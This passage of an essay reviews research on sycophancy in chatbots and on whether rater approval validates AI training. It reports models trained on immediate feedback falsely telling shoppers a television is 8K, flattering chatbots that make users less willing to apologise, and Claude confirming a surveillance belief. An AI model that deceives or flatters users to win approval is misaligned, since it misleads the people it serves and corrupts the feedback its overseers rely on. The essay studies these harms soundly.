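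The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from such a post and read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Across the experiments, participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

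If these participants had been raters, their comparisons would have trained a model to make people less willing to apologize. That is bad only if they had something to apologize for. The community had judged them to be at fault in the imagined dilemmas, but nobody established fault in the live chats, so some participants may have been right to stand firm. The experiments also compared flattery only with disapproval, not with a neutral model, so some of the difference may come from people who disliked being told off and became more apologetic as a result.

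*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral model. The researchers used GPT-4o throughout and removed leftover praise and agreement from its neutral answers in a second step. In a separate study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral version. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but this result is a reason to suspect that disapproval explains part of the effect they found.

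The harms that Ibrahim and colleagues did find were small and took longer to appear. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal topics chosen because uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic version felt more understood than users of the neutral one and found the conversations more helpful. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70). They did not spend less time with other people, become less intellectually humble or feel less understood by others.

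A difference of 0.19 points would matter little to any one person, though it could matter across hundreds of millions of users. For validation, the direction of the difference is more important than its size. The higher-rated version did not produce better outcomes on any of these measures, and its outcome on social satisfaction was slightly worse.

When the researchers let 500 other people try all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other versions to say that it gave the most useful advice. This raises doubts about one remedy in OpenAI's first account, letting users choose among several default personalities, because many users would presumably choose the flattering one.

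A defender of user choice could fairly object that the experiments don't prove flattery is bad for people. An adult who wants encouragement after a bad day may be getting exactly what they need, and a drop in willingness to apologize is a harm only by somebody's standard. But validation concerns a specific intended use, and OpenAI described its goal for ChatGPT as helping users explore ideas, make decisions or envision possibilities. Someone deciding whether to end a friendship needs to hear considerations they have missed, and a high rating for making them feel understood is poor evidence that the response raised any.

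### How approval changes over a month

Raters usually judge an answer within minutes, and novelty may account for some of their approval. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", that is, more or less inclined to joke, claim feelings and show personal interest in the user. Such warmth appeals to users in a similar way to agreement, though the two are not the same.

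After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging out of 100 than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm versions and partly because they came to like the cooler ones. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences of the kind developers train on systematically overestimate long-term approval. The preference did not reverse, so a developer who relied on first impressions would still have picked the version people found slightly more engaging after a month, but would have greatly overestimated its advantage.

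Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve participants' psychological or social health. Users of the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100, and this kind of attachment grew over the month as their enjoyment fell. Continued use could therefore be a misleading measure too, because people may keep returning to a chatbot they like less and that does them no good.

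Even a user's decision to follow a model's advice is weak evidence that the advice helped. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed a personal matter such as their health with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve.

### Judging after the consequences

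If first impressions mislead, developers could wait until raters know how things turned out. To avoid that wait, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a language model simulates the consequences and the evaluator sees them before giving feedback.

Liang and colleagues' main example is a shopping assistant that can see the features of three products. The customer cannot see them and has to ask. They define the true utility U of a conversation as 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys something that lacks a feature they need. If the customer buys something suitable, U is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

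A customer who gives feedback at the end of the conversation has to predict U. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback are

immediate value = Σ b(s) · U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) · U(s)

where s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having or lacking 8K resolution. The weights b(s) are the customer's beliefs after talking to the assistant, and the weights w(s) come from the simulator. The assistant can change b by what it tells the customer. It cannot change w in this way, because the simulator works from the facts and not from the conversation.

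Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and none of the three has that resolution. An honest assistant tells them so, they buy nothing, and the immediate and hindsight values are both 0. A dishonest assistant tells them that the cheapest set is 8K. If they are 90% convinced, the immediate value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so training on immediate feedback rewards the lie. The simulator then reveals that the set is not 8K, so the hindsight value is −1 and training on hindsight feedback penalizes the lie.

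The trained models behaved much like this. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero, and in one example the model falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution. With hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and utility rose. Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the evaluator and the simulator, so no people took part in this training. Afterwards, 200 people each shopped with one of two trained assistants, rated it, learned whether their purchase met the requirement and rated it again.

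| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome. A developer who compared the assistants only on immediate satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

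Liang and colleagues also tested how well a customer's immediate rating predicted the utility they actually got. The two were clearly correlated for the assistant trained on hindsight, but there was no significant correlation for the assistant trained on immediate feedback. With about a hundred customers per assistant, the study could have missed a weak correlation. Still, the result comes close to directly demonstrating why independence matters, because immediate approval predicted utility much less well for the assistant trained on it than for the other.

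Hindsight brings feedback closer to the conditions of use because the evaluator learns something about what the answer led to. But its success here depended on a need that was easy to state. A program can check whether a television is 8K, so the simulated outcome amounted to verification against the customer's written requirement. For advice about a friendship, the simulator would have to predict how two people will behave for months, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex situations will need more elaborate simulations. The assistant can't manipulate the simulator into an error, but if the simulator wrongly predicts that a product works well, training will teach the assistant to recommend it.

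### When approval does track benefit

People's approval was sometimes a useful signal in these studies. InstructGPT's raters rewarded a model that made up less. In the replication by Chandna and colleagues, training on general human preferences also made a model more accurate once it and the reward model had the full text. In both cases, someone with the text could have checked the answer against it.

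People can sometimes recognize a benefit in personal matters too. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a chatbot that tried to change how people thought about a breakup, and reported that a single session produced a lasting reduction in distress. When asked afterward whether they would recommend it, 94 users gave the chatbot an average of 7.92 out of 10. The average was 5.80 among 109 people in a control group who only filled in surveys on an app. Approval and benefit went together, perhaps because people can tell whether they feel less distressed. But the control group had no chatbot, so the ratings don't show that people could tell a helpful chatbot from one that merely agreed with them.

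Raters' approval seems to predict fitness for use well when the rater can observe the benefit, but poorly when the harm comes later or falls on someone else. For example, when a user never apologizes after a conflict, this hurts the other person, who does not rate the chatbot.

The question put to raters also matters. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging and likeable but no more helpful, and their helpfulness ratings held steady through the month. A developer who asked only about helpfulness would have avoided rewarding warmth for its own sake. The same approach wouldn't have avoided rewarding sycophancy, because Ibrahim and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful.

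Developers could instead ask raters about sycophancy directly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants rated deliberately sycophantic chatbots as 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than others. So people can notice flattery and still reward it when asked only which answer they prefer. They may be worse at noticing it when it concerns them personally. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Adding such a question would belong to the instruction loop, and somebody would first have to suspect that sycophancy was a problem.

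### Feedback from people in real use

Users know their own circumstances, which paid raters usually don't, and they may find out what happened after they used a response. Their feedback therefore reflects the conditions of use better than any rater's comparison does. Whether it counts as validation depends on what users are reacting to and what developers do with the feedback.

The largest body of evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or did the study with its data. They had a language model classify more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, looking for ones that could lead a user to believe something false or to leave moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. Examples include Claude confirming a user's belief that the government was watching them and scripting a user's every message to a romantic partner.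 In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, severe cases of each kind occurred less than once per thousand.

Users gave conversations with any of the three risks a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief because of the conversation. But it was well below average when users seemed to have acted on the model's advice or adopted its moral judgment against their own values. These users often expressed regret. Some, for instance, sent a message the model had drafted and soon wished they hadn't.

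This pattern fits the experiments with hindsight. Users give a harmful conversation a lower rating once they notice the harm, and a person who has come to believe in a conspiracy theory has not noticed any. The evidence is observational. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Users who regret a decision may never return to the chat to report it, so even informative thumbs-down ratings will be rarer than the harms.

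Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers would pass this preference on to a policy. For each of 360 invented prompts designed to elicit risky answers, they generated 32 answers and picked those that the reward model scored highest. Stronger selection did not change the share of risky answers much. The reward model did not favor risky answers, as users apparently did, but it did little to screen them out. The classifier that labeled the answers was noisy, which may have hidden a small effect in either direction.

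User feedback stops being an independent check once developers train on it, as the GPT-4o update showed. A better signal only delays this problem. OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, which should penalize answers that people come to regret. But if long-term satisfaction becomes a reward, the model will learn whatever raises it, and Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that this might include making users sad to leave. Developers would then need other evidence, such as users' health or the quality of their decisions, to find out whether satisfied users were better off.

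For that reason, it makes sense to keep some user data out of training. Meta's live tests of its character chatbot provided such data when chat use fell for a version that the reward model had strongly preferred. Chat use is a crude measure of what users need, but it was useful there because it could contradict the reward model.

A single piece of feedback can also serve either purpose. Suppose a user sends someone an angry message that the model wrote, regrets it and gives the model a thumbs-down. Used as a training label, the thumbs-down makes similar drafts less likely, and the designers may never hear of it. If they investigate it, they may realize that the model should have asked whether the user wanted to send anything, a requirement missing from the raters' instructions. They could do this without reading private chats. Sharma and colleagues found the pattern of regretted messages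 in automatic summaries of many conversations, which included users' complaints that the words they had sent did not sound like them.
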